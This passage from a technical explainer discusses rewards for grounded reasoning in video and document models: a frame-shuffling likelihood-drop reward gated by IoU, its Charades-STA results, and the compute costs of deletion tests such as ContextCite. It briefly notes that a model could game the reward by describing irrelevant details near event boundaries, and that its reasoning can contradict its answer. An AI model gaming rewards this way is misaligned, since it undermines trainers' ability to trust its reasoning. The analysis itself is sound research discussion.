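*DeFacto* (2025) rewards the model for selecting the right region and answering correctly when the evidence is visible. If a mask hides the evidence, the correct response is to abstain. This teaches the model not to answer from memory, but it would penalise a correct answer based on a second valid region that the mask missed.

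### Shuffling video frames

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding*, apply the idea to finding an event in a video. The model reasons in text and then gives a start and end time. To test the reasoning, a program shuffles the frames in a three-second window around the true start and another around the true end. If the reasoning depends on what happens at those moments, it should become less likely. For reasoning $r_i$ with $|r_i|$ tokens, original video $V$, shuffled video $V'$ and question $Q$, the drop is

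$$d_i = \frac{1}{|r_i|}\Big[\log \pi(r_i \mid V, Q) - \log \pi(r_i \mid V', Q)\Big]$$

A response gets an extra 0.3 if its drop is above the average for its group and its predicted interval has an IoU above 0.7 with the true one. In the pump case, a prediction of 31:10 to 31:36 would meet the IoU condition, with an IoU of 0.87, but 31:20 to 31:50 would fall short at 0.5.

The gate is there because a response can depend on those frames and still be wrong, for example by confidently describing the wrong event. The table shows how often the model found events in Charades-STA, a set of videos of everyday indoor activities, with an IoU above 0.5.

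| IoU required for the extra reward | Events found |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 61.8% |
| 0.5 | 63.6% |
| 0.7 | 64.8% |
| 1.0 (in effect, no extra reward) | 63.9% |

The model did worse with a loose gate than with no shuffling reward. Shuffling the whole video instead of only the frames near the boundaries gave 63.5%, probably because that change is too easy to notice.

The reward has a modest effect. It added 0.9 points to the full method, which first trains the model on reasoning built from timestamped captions, and 2.0 points to a version without that first step. The reward compares each drop with the group average, so drops slightly above average earn the full 0.3 even if every drop in the group is close to zero.

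The reward would do little for the engineer's remark, because shuffling frames leaves the soundtrack unchanged.

A drop in likelihood shows that the written reasoning is sensitive to the frames, but not that the reasoning determined the answer. When the trained model skipped its reasoning at test time, its score on Charades-STA stayed at 64.8%, and its scores on two other sets fell by 0.9 and 1.5 points. Zheng, Yin and colleagues also show a response whose reasoning gives the right times but whose final answer contradicts them. A model that found the event could also earn the reward by describing irrelevant details near the event's start and end.

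### What the extra runs cost

The shuffling reward needs one extra pass through the model for each response, which made training steps 13.8% longer. ContextCite needs about 32 times as much compute as generating the response. Its runs are independent, so a trainer with enough hardware can do them all at once.

Deletion tests take much more compute when inputs are long. The pump input is about 330,000 tokens long, and the model can read it once for eight responses to the same question. If each response has three cited statements, the necessity test could require reading 24 different shortened inputs, or nearly 8 million tokens. ContextCite's deletions don't depend on what a response cites, so all eight responses could share 32 inputs of about half the length, or 5.3 million tokens in total.

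A trainer can save compute by running the necessity test only on responses with correct answers, much as the IoU gate restricts the shuffling reward. In the earlier group, two of the eight responses were correct, so the test would need six shortened inputs instead of 24.
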